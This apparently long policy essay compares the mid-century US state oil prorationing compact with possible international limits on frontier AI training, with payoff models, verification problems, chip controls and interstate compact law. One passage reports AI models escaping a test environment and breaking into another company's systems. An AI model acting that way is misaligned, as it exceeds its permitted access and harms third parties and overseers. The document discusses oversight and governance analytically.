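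These problems weaken the estimate of how stable prices were, but they do not explain the idle wells. Prices had also collapsed in 1931 and 1933, when the same fields produced without effective limits. Together, the idle wells and the earlier collapses are good evidence that the states held up the price.

Libecap found that the states maintained the nominal price of oil. This let inflation erode the real price, which a profit-maximising cartel would have kept up. If oil stays at $3 a barrel for ten years while inflation runs at 2 percent a year, its real price falls by about 18 percent. State officials may have preferred this to regular price increases, which motorists and Congress would have noticed.

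### Texas and the sharing of cuts

If Texas had been the swing producer, its output would have varied much more than that of the other states. Libecap tested this by comparing the coefficient of variation of output across six states: California, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas. The coefficient is

*v* = *σ* / *μ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a state's output and *μ* is its average. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare a large state with a small one.

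Suppose national demand alternates between 2.4 and 2.6 million barrels a day, with Texas supplying an average of 1 million and the other states together supplying an average of 1.5 million. The table gives the coefficients for two ways of adjusting to demand. The figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Texas output, barrels a day | Other states' output, barrels a day | *v* for Texas | *v* for the others |
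|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas makes every adjustment | 900,000 to 1,100,000 | 1,500,000 | 10% | 0% |
| All states adjust in proportion | 960,000 to 1,040,000 | 1,440,000 to 1,560,000 | 4% | 4% |

Libecap found that the states shared the adjustments and that Texas was not a swing producer. He again found that the states were sharing the market when he used a method that the economist James Griffin had developed to study OPEC.

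This result is stronger evidence against a swing producer than for a cartel. Competing producers also tend to reduce output when demand falls, so the oil states would have made cuts together to some extent even if each had ignored the others. The evidence that they were restricting supply has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the idle wells.

The Justice Department's staff seemed to take a different view of Texas. They described its output as the "national balance wheel" because the Railroad Commission watched supplies from all over the country when it set the state's total. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if idle capacity is distinguished from changes in output. Texas could hold much of the country's idle capacity year after year, and so do a great deal to support the price, without varying its output from month to month more than other states did.

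*Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, by Libecap and James Smith, adds that Texas could not adjust its total enough to keep the states' combined output in line with a target price. Politics also influenced how Texas divided its total among producers, which favoured those with high costs.

A cartel maximizing its total profit would have done the opposite. Suppose oil sells for $3 a barrel and costs 50 cents a barrel to produce at one well and $2.50 at another. If total output stays the same, moving 100 barrels of production from the low-cost well to the high-cost one leaves revenue unchanged and raises costs by $200. The owner of the high-cost well gains $50 in profit, and the owner of the low-cost well loses $250.

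Texas and the other states accepted this loss because many voters owned, worked at or drew royalties from the high-cost wells. Exempting stripper wells may have prevented some physical waste, but it made the country's oil more expensive to produce, because cheaper wells could have supplied the same oil.

### The companies' interest in a high price

Many of the large companies that posted the price of crude both produced and refined oil, so a high price raised the profits of their wells but also the costs of their refineries. The federal tax system made a high price more attractive to them.

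Under the oil depletion allowance, a producer could exclude 27.5 percent of the value of its oil from taxable income, up to half of its net income from the property. Refining profits got no such treatment. Suppose the price of crude rises by $1 a barrel. Let *k* be the fraction of its crude that a company produces itself, *f* the fraction of the increase that it recovers by charging more for gasoline and other products, and *t* the tax rate. If the cap on the allowance does not apply, the company's after-tax profit for each barrel it refines changes by

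*k* × (1 − 0.725*t*) − (1 − *f*) × (1 − *t*)

dollars. The first part is what the company gains on its own oil, and the second is what its refineries lose.

At the 1967 corporate tax rate of 48 percent, a company that could not raise its product prices gained from an increase in the crude price only if it produced at least 80 percent of the crude it used. According to the Justice Department memo, the integrated companies as a group produced about two thirds of the crude they needed. A company with that share would gain if it recovered about a sixth of the increase from its customers.

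Many large companies therefore had good reason to keep posted prices up, and the department's staff suspected them of shifting profits from refining or marketing to crude. But the companies had wanted higher prices in 1931 too and could not stop small producers from pumping, so they needed the states' limits to make their posted prices last.

The staff also questioned whether a stable price encouraged companies to look for oil, as supporters of the system argued. Producers' cash income from crude had risen in each of the previous ten years, but their spending on exploration did not seem to have kept up.

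### What the Attorney General found

The Attorney General's early reports on the compact were friendly, and those of 1957 and 1958 called it a unique example of effective voluntary cooperation between states. In a July 1967 report, Attorney General Ramsey Clark concluded that there was no evidence of collusion among the states and that their prorationing decisions still differed. In a memo attached to the report, his staff was much more critical of the system as a whole and found that the markets where producers sold their crude were not competitive "in any real sense".

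Clark's conclusion and Libecap's are compatible. Collusion requires some kind of agreement, while Libecap measured what happened to output and prices. A commission could use the Bureau's figures to set a total that supported the price without promising its neighbours anything. Clark also answered only the narrow question Congress had set.

The staff doubted that the states could have agreed on a common policy even if they had tried, because the states sold to different buyers, had fields at different stages of development and wanted larger shares of the market. This described the states' normal relations reasonably well, but it was too strong as a general rule, since six states had shut their wells within four days of each other in 1939.

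According to the memo, no official was in a practical position to decide that the price of oil had gone too high. The states said they made no real effort to consider how their limits affected prices, and left that problem to the federal government. Federal officials could respond by suspending the Connally Act, but they had never done so because it would have disrupted the whole control system, which was out of proportion to anything but an extreme price increase.

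### How much the compact itself did

When the subcommittee's chairman, Torbert Macdonald, asked whether the Commission had any part in setting state quotas, Byrd answered, "Nothing whatsoever." Byrd was the Commission's lawyer and could be expected to say so, but the membership supports his answer. By 1967 about 30 states had joined the compact, and only seven states had market-demand laws. Most members therefore had no law for matching output to demand, and joining did not require them to pass one. California, one of the country's three largest producers, was still not a member.

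Congressional consent to the compact lapsed in September 1971, but Texas kept limiting its output for months without it. This shows that the limits did not depend on the compact's legal standing, though it is only a rough test of the compact's influence because the Commission kept meeting.

Byrd's answer leaves out the Commission's informal role. Officials seem to have used compact meetings to discuss more than engineering, judging by Libecap's source on the pressure to conform to output rules and the private letters from the 1939 shutdown. The meetings gave them a lawful and regular reason to talk. But most of the documented cases come from the 1930s, when the system was new and prices were low. By 1967 the Justice Department's staff saw the Commission mainly as a forum for discussion and a point of contact with the federal government.

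The compact's clearest collective action on supply concerned foreign oil. In March 1967 its executive committee passed a resolution against weakening the federal limits on oil imports, which it said provided long-term stability and an incentive to find oil. Limiting imports supports the domestic price in much the same way as limiting domestic output, but the price disclaimer in Article V covered only limits on production.

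The state commissions, the Bureau's forecasts and the federal ban on hot oil could probably have produced a similar result without the compact, although states might have trusted each other less in an emergency like the one in August 1939.

### Imports

The states could support the price only while they supplied nearly all the oil that American refineries used. According to Libecap, crude imports rose from 2 percent of domestic production in 1937 to 11 percent by 1955. Oil from Venezuela and the Middle East was cheaper, and no American state could limit its production.

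In the share formula, imports made Texas a smaller part of the market that set its price. They also let foreign producers fill the gap when Texas cut back. The Texas Railroad Commission could have cut output further, but its producers would have lost sales and importers would have gained more of the market. Instead, it led the state agencies in lobbying Congress for import controls.

The federal government first tried voluntary limits on oil imports. In 1955 a Cabinet committee recommended that the government act if imports rose well above their 1954 share of total supply, which was just under 10 percent. Officials asked companies to hold back imports, and in 1957 the government gave each importer a quota under a formal but voluntary programme. It later refused to buy oil products from companies that did not comply.

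The voluntary programme lasted less than two years. On March 10, 1959, President Eisenhower made the limits mandatory, arguing that imports threatened national security by weakening the domestic industry. The government divided the permitted imports among refiners under a formula that favoured small ones. A refiner could not sell its quota oil but could exchange it for domestic crude, so even inland refiners benefited somewhat from the cheaper foreign supply.

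The state system therefore survived the 1960s behind a binding federal barrier to imports. Its members still set their own limits voluntarily, but they could do so because the barrier kept out most foreign competition. Udall acknowledged in a 1963 letter to the Compact Commission that domestic production was subject to a "supply control system based upon state statutes". He also said that the limited participation of some producing states had made the system less effective.

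Domestic competition was growing as well. Companies were finding large fields under federal waters off Louisiana, where the Interior Department had authority over production. The states also did not limit the liquids that companies extracted from natural gas. In the early 1960s, the Railroad Commission often allowed non-exempt wells to produce only eight or nine days a month.

### The end of the limits in 1972

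Rising demand ended the system. By the early 1970s Americans were using more oil than domestic wells and permitted imports could comfortably supply, and the idle capacity that Johnson had described in 1967 was disappearing. On March 16, 1972, the Railroad Commission set the next month's allowable at 100 percent (The Texas Observer, 2008).

A limit equal to capacity restrains no one. The commission still had the legal power to reduce output, but it could no longer respond to a shortage by letting wells run for more days. OPEC's members soon had far more influence over the price than Texas did. When Arab producers cut exports to the United States in October 1973, American states had no large reserve of idle wells to replace the lost oil.

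The states thus stopped restricting output because they no longer needed to, not because a dispute among them or a ruling against the compact forced them to. Their system had lasted almost four decades, but it never faced a long surplus in a market open to foreign oil, which would have been a harder test.

### Proposals to bring the limits back

Some Americans proposed reviving the limits after the shale boom created a new surplus. In November 2014 Saudi Arabia announced it would stop acting as a swing producer because it was losing sales to higher-cost American shale oil. Smith (2015) suggested in *A Texas-based oil cartel?* that the United States could restore a domestic cartel structure if it wanted a stable market.

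The proposal became more serious in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand so sharply that the price of American crude briefly fell below zero. Two Texas producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked the Railroad Commission to limit the state's output again. The commission held a hearing and dismissed the request in May by two votes to one.

The Texas commissioners argued that low prices would reduce production without any order from them. Phenomenal World (2020) conceded that American producers had cut back quickly, but argued that they might raise output just as quickly when the price recovered and cause another crash. It proposed that the states set limits again, coordinated by the Compact Commission, and that the United States join OPEC and its partners in deciding how much oil to produce.

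The share formula suggests that Texas was right to be wary of cutting output alone. In 1941 it produced 36 percent of the oil in a national market with few imports. By 2020 it was selling into a world market and produced about 5 percent of the world's oil. With an elasticity of 0.2, a state with that share loses about 0.75 percent of its revenue for every 1 percent it cuts from its output. The proposal to join the foreign producers addressed this problem, but neither Texas nor the Compact Commission could make the decision it required.

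The Commission is still based in Oklahoma City, and governors still represent their states on it. It drafts model rules, compares state regulations and studies problems such as abandoned wells and the underground storage of carbon dioxide, but it does not set production limits.

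## Would the oil states' arrangement work for nations restraining AI training?

Some countries may want to restrain frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable AI models. The case for using the oil states as their model depends on six premises:

1. The members gain from joint restraint.
2. Each member can observe how much the others produce.
3. A body they trust can publish a common number.
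4. Supply from outside the group is small, or the members can keep it out.
5. Something stronger stands behind the voluntary arrangement.
6. A large member will bear much of the cost.

The oil states met all six conditions, at least roughly, from 1935 until imports grew in the 1950s. If the countries that train frontier models also meet them, each could set its own limit with a shared figure in mind, and they might not need a binding treaty.

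### Proposals from companies and governments

As in oil, people in the industry were the first to ask the government to act. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints counts showing that nearly a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

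That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Every company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement named antitrust law as one of the problems. It had also been a problem for the oil companies' 1929 plan.

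*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. The law's most specific part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

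Governments have moved more cautiously. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

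President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump came home announcing "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the Dialogue by the November deadline, because news accounts of the summit describe only the leaders' talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

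Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a detailed draft treaty. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, far fewer than outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The countries would track AI chips to verify the limit, and would also ban some kinds of research. The team conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

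Any slowdown faces strong opposition. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He rejected Amodei's September proposal, and Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

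Others think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026).

### Who gains from restraint

When the oil states cut output together, the price rose by more than the quantity fell, so each state took in more money. A country that restrains frontier training, by contrast, gives up revenue, and perhaps its lead over rivals, to reduce the chance of a disaster that would hurt other countries too.

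Let *c* be the revenue a country loses by slowing down, *d* the value of the position it loses if its rival does not slow down, and *L* its loss if an AI disaster happens. Let *p*₁ be the reduction in the chance of a disaster when one country slows down, and *p*₂ the reduction when both do. Slowing down alone is worth

*p*₁ × *L* − *c* − *d*

to the country, and slowing down together is worth

*p*₂ × *L* − *c*

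All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are two equal countries, with *c* at $200 billion, *d* at $300 billion and *L* at $20 trillion. Restraint by one country lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, and restraint by both lowers it by two points. If only one slows down, it loses $300 billion of position to the other.

| Who slows down | Effect on the first country |
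|---|---|
| Both countries | +$200 billion |
| Only the second country | +$400 billion |
| Neither country | 0 |
| Only the first country | −$400 billion |

Both countries do better by slowing down together than by racing, but each does better still if only the other slows down. Adams and Baker ranked their choices the same way when they shared an oil pool. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position the same way.

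The ranking depends on *p*₂, however, which nobody can observe. With these figures, joint restraint pays only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. A government that estimated the reduction at half a point would expect to lose $100 billion, and would refuse even if it fully trusted the other side. Oil commissioners could tell from the posted price within days whether a cut was working, but governments that slowed AI training would have no similar way to see whether they had prevented a disaster.

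The people who would have to agree are far apart on the size of the risk. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a badly controlled group of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage through the internet, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Trump has called AI "almost completely good". After the Shenzhen summit, he told a reporter that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

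Governments do sometimes make sacrifices to reduce a shared danger. Some of the experts Nolan cites would model an AI agreement on nuclear arms control, which fits this premise better than oil does. Each side in an arms treaty gives up something it wants because it fears what the other would do without the treaty. But nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities before the superpowers negotiated limits on them. The AI incidents of 2026 have alarmed people in the industry without doing much economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges.

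AI companies might profit from restraint, as oil producers did. Amodei expects that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Le Pogam argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower one. If the critics are right, the leading companies have a sound reason to support joint limits, and the public has the same reason to distrust them as it had to distrust the oil companies.

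### Observing the output

Oil is hard to hide in large quantities, though East Texas producers still exceeded their allowable by about an eighth in September 1934.

Frontier training also needs large physical equipment. It takes place in data centres full of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and which only a few companies can design and make. A government that tracked the chips could find most of the places where another country could train a frontier model. Trump has announced that he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, more of the equipment will be where the American government can monitor it.

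But the same chips can train a model or run one for customers, so an inspector who counts chips still has to find out what they are doing. And computation is only an input. Developers keep finding methods that need less of it to reach the same ability. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If *N*₀ is the computation a certain ability needs today and *h* is the halving time, then after *t* months it needs

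*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(−*t* / *h*)

Suppose countries cap training runs at an eighth of the compute needed for some dangerous ability. The compute needed must halve three times before a run with that ability fits under the cap. This takes two years if *h* is eight months, and between 15 months and three and a half years over Epoch's range. The halving time may now be shorter than Epoch's estimate, which covers years when people did nearly all of the research. Amodei's main reason for wanting a slowdown is that AI now speeds up AI research. If the halving time fell to four months, a run with the dangerous ability would fit under the cap after one year.

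The oil states never had this problem, since a barrel of oil was the same size in 1972 as in 1935. Countries could lower an AI cap on a schedule, but they would need to know *h* to set the schedule. The MIRI team would instead restrict the research. This would address the cause, but a government would find it much harder to check what a few hundred researchers were studying than to monitor a data center the size of several warehouses.

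Some of the most dangerous activity also takes place before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A foreign government watching from outside has little chance of seeing such activity if the developer itself can miss it for days.

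Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. He considers this the key to verifying any commitment about pace. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do it, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access employees have, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Texas oil producers had no comparable secret, since the way to pump oil was common knowledge.

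The secrecy problem would be much worse between countries. An American developer would have to admit inspectors whom Beijing trusted, and a Chinese developer inspectors whom Washington trusted. Each would fear that the inspectors would leak its methods. Observation would therefore work well enough for a limit on very large data centres, which a country could check from outside, but poorly for a limit on how soon a company may use a new model to help develop the next one.

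### A number in place of market demand

The oil states could limit output separately because the Bureau of Mines gave them all the same monthly forecast of market demand. A similar forecast of demand for AI would be useless as a limit on training, because customers want more capable models and a limit set to meet that demand would let companies continue at whatever pace they were already keeping.

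Countries have several other quantities to choose from:

| Quantity | What speaks for it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one training run | Inspectors could check it against chips and electricity use | Better methods wear it away |
| Each country's share of all training computation | It resembles the oil states' quotas | Countries would have to bargain over the shares |
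| A threshold of capability | It is aimed at the danger itself | Both sides would need to accept the tests |
| Days between training a model and using it for AI research | It is the same for everyone and needs no division into shares | Outsiders could hardly observe it |

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation. Under his proposal, regulators would block a model that passed a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. He would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, such as CAISI, the U.S. government's AI standards body. According to Diario TI, he suggested no values himself. Setting the values is the hardest part, and the Bureau of Mines did that job for oil every month.

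The best counterpart to market demand may be the level of capability that existing safeguards can handle. The Bureau estimated how much oil the market could absorb at the current price. An AI agency could estimate how capable a model can become while developers can still control it and prevent its misuse, and governments could base their limits on that estimate.

Evaluators can measure only part of this. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test what models can do in areas like biology and cyberattack. The non-profit METR estimates the length of task that a model can finish on its own about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. These tests measure a model's abilities much better than the strength of its safeguards. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement said that evaluators can test whether an AI behaves well, but added,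 "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

Errors would also be harder to discover than they were in oil. When the Bureau's forecast was too high, unsold crude filled the storage tanks within weeks, and the commissions could cut the next month's total. An agency that overestimated the strength of the safeguards might see no sign of its error for a year, and might then discover it through an accident.

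A waiting period avoids most of this measurement. The agency would only have to decide which models were advanced enough to count, and each developer would then wait the same number of days. But the length of the wait matters a great deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

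Those totals are upper limits on the time gained, because developers can keep using the previous model for research while they wait and can prepare experiments for the new one. A company might also train fewer, larger generations to avoid some of the waits. Still, two governments that distrust each other would find it easier to agree on a rule expressed in days than on a division of the world's computation, because neither would have to accept the smaller share.

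It is less clear who would publish the number. The states accepted the Bureau's forecast partly because the Bureau belonged to a federal government above all of them, and no agency has that position over the United States and China. Beijing is very unlikely to accept a threshold from CAISSI. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The planned exchange of testing methods is the most promising step on this premise. If each country's agency ran the same tests on its own country's models, the two could at least compare results, although each would have to trust the other to report them honestly.

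### Chinese and open-weight models

Imports supplied little of America's oil in the 1930s, and when they grew, the federal government kept most of them out. In AI, the outside supply that most worries American officials comes from China.

Chinese AI models are not very far behind American ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He had a reason to stress how narrow the gap was, since he was describing how delay hurts his own company, but also a reason to make it look wide, since he was arguing that America had room to slow down. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially in the ability to keep advancing the frontier after catching up.

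The lead limits how long one side can slow down alone. Measure it in months of progress at the normal pace and call it *G*. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of that pace while the follower moves at a fraction *f*, the follower catches up after

*t* = *G* / (*f* − *r*)

months. The table uses Amodei's 6 to 12 months for *G*. The speeds are illustrative.

| Leader's pace | Catch-up time if the follower keeps its normal pace | Catch-up time if the follower slows to three quarters |
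|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of normal | 24 to 48 months | Never |
| Half of normal | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 48 months |
| Stopped | 6 to 12 months | 8 to 16 months |

The last column matters because followers partly depend on the leader. A company can train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the better model. If American companies slow down, others have less to copy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against both practices, along with tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy.

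Chips are the closest thing AI has to an import barrier. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and that American export controls protect it. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. On November 16 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference, perhaps with better methods or by copying.

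The barrier has weaknesses that the oil import quotas did not. Trump himself pointed out that if America doesn't sell chips to China, China will make its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies were already ordering few of the chips they could legally buy while trying to build up their own supply. Chip controls also come too late for models that already exist. Chinese developers have released many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Roytburg describes Beijing as using open-source AI to court the rest of the world.

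An outside producer with 2 percent of the oil supply could do little damage, because each barrel could be used only once. Open-weight AI models can be copied without limit, so a single outsider that trains a dangerously capable model and publishes it makes it available to everyone. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need to know how capable the best outside model is, even if outsiders account for only a small share of training.

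The premise also contains a conflict that the oil states did not face. They wanted to keep Venezuelan oil out and did not need Venezuela's cooperation. The United States wants to hold China back but also needs it to join a slowdown, because a slowdown without China would last only until the American lead was gone. Each new chip restriction makes a unilateral slowdown safer for Washington but gives Beijing another reason to see an agreement as a trap. Both policies could still work if Washington offered to relax the controls in return for verified limits, much as countries trade away weapons in arms talks. Amodei, however, wants to negotiate on safety while keeping the controls.

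### What stands behind a voluntary agreement

The oil states chose their own limits, but federal law barred oil produced beyond those limits from crossing state lines, and for a time the states feared that Congress would take over if they failed. AI companies in the United States face a similar threat. The federal government has already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Like the federal-control bills of 1934, such proposals give companies a reason to accept milder rules, but only if the companies think Congress might pass the proposals.

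Nothing comparable has authority over the American and Chinese governments. Their agreement in Shenzhen that people must take part in military decisions made with AI shows how little they have committed to so far. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and the public knows of it mainly from a television interview with Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

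Two large countries might manage without an enforcer, because each can punish the other by dropping its own limits. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Having few parties helped in oil too. The field with the fewest owners was the one where they limited output by private agreement. The threat to abandon the limits was weak against a small producer like Illinois, but it is much more believable between two countries of similar weight.

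If the figures in the first table are yearly amounts, a country that cheats gains an extra $200 billion for every year it goes undetected. Once the other side finds out and the agreement ends, the cheating country loses the $200 billion a year that joint restraint was worth. Over a five-year agreement, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than two and a half years. Good inspection could therefore do much of what an enforcer would do.

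This reasoning fails if one country can win the race for good. Illinois gained sales from its boom but could not win the oil market permanently. Trump has said "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, and many people in the industry also expect the first country with self-improving AI to gain a lasting advantage. If they are right, a country that hides its cheating long enough will never face retaliation. Even if they are wrong, a government that believes them will be afraid to wait. The threat of a renewed race can support an agreement about incidents or testing, where a broken promise does little harm, much better than it can support a limit on training.

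Restricting the supply of chips could be a firmer sanction. The United States and its allies control most of the equipment for making the best chips, and could refuse to sell to any country that broke an agreement. This might restrain a country that depended on those suppliers, but China is trying to end its dependence, and nobody could use the sanction against the United States.

### Who would bear the cost

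Texas held much of the country's idle oil capacity, and its large market share let it gain from the higher price. The United States is the obvious candidate to hold back the most capacity in AI, because it has the leading companies and the most computing power. But slowing AI training would not bring the American treasury any gain from higher prices, so the country's size alone would not reward it for restraint.

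The leading country has some lead to spare, which is the nearest AI counterpart to Texas's idle wells. A country that is 12 months ahead can move at half the normal pace for a year and still be six months ahead at the end. It would lose profits and a margin of safety, but it would reduce the risk more than any other country could, because its models are the most capable. Thezvi doubts that Americans would use up the whole lead, though he thinks they might give up part of it.

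Anthropic's delay gives some idea of how much of a lead restraint could use up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". That is nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead of its closest American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead of a country 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, although the price had been low the week before and one morning's trading proves very little.

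Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. These releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, but they show how quickly a company that holds back alone could lose customers, and why Amodei wants a law that covers every frontier developer.

The American government has so far declined to take the role Texas played. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after Shenzhen, and he described American leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, giving up some of the American lead to slow the race would make the country less safe. Texas officials disliked losing sales to Oklahoma, but they never thought Oklahoma's oil endangered them. In August 1939 they could shut their wells first and give the other states a few days to follow. An American president who slowed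 training first would have to wait much longer to learn whether China had done the same, and would have less reliable ways of finding out.

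## Could American states make a compact to limit AI training?

American states are subject to Congress and the federal courts, whereas the United States and China have no authority above them. Congress could turn a compact between states into federal law, or it could bar states from limiting frontier training. Searches of the web, news reports and research papers up to early December 2026 found no proposal for an interstate AI compact. Some writers use "compact" more loosely, as in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls for strong federal standards that preserve the states' authority.

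### When a compact needs the consent of Congress

The Constitution forbids a state to make "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has read this clause more narrowly than its literal wording, which would require consent for even minor agreements, such as sharing road equipment.

Virginia and Tennessee had accepted a surveyed line as their border in 1803. Virginia later asked the Supreme Court to void the agreement because Congress had never voted on it, and lost. Justice Stephen Field wrote that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that tend to increase their political power and may encroach on federal supremacy. Two states could agree to drain a malarial swamp on their border, for example, without asking Congress. Field also found that Congress had implicitly consented to this border,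 because it had long relied on the line when drawing judicial and tax districts.

The Supreme Court used Field's test to decide *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). A group of states had made a compact, without Congress's consent, to tax multistate companies more consistently. Their commission could propose tax rules and audit companies for the members. U.S. Steel and other companies facing audits sued, and the Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that no member had gained a power it lacked on its own, and that each could reject the commission's rules and leave whenever it liked. Joint audits might put more pressure on companies, but Powell considered only whether the states had gained power at the federal government's expense.

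The oil compact would pass this test easily, which supports Richard Byrd's view that it probably did not need consent. An AI commission that could order companies in every member state to stop training would be much harder to defend without consent, because the states would have handed it some of their authority and federal officials treat frontier AI as a matter of national security.

In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Supreme Court held that when Congress consents to an interstate agreement on a subject it could legislate on itself, the agreement becomes federal law. Federal courts then have the final say on what the agreement means, and it overrides conflicting state law. The Court found that an interstate agreement on transferring prisoners entitled a Pennsylvania prisoner to a hearing before the state sent him to New Jersey for trial. Congress had consented to that agreement in advance,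 through a 1934 act that let states cooperate against crime. It could also consent to an AI compact before any states had agreed on a text.

States can also act in parallel without a compact. Massachusetts and Connecticut, for example, passed similar laws that let bank holding companies from elsewhere in New England buy local banks but excluded those from outside the region, including New York. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), opponents argued that the two laws amounted to an unapproved compact and discriminated against interstate commerce.

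The Court doubted that the states had made an agreement. They had set up no joint body, neither law depended on what the other state did, and either state could repeal its law alone. Even if there was an agreement, it took no power from the federal government. The commerce objection failed because Congress had passed a banking law that let states decide which out-of-state companies could buy their banks. When Congress plainly authorises a state restriction, opponents cannot challenge it as a burden on interstate commerce.

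### Three legal routes

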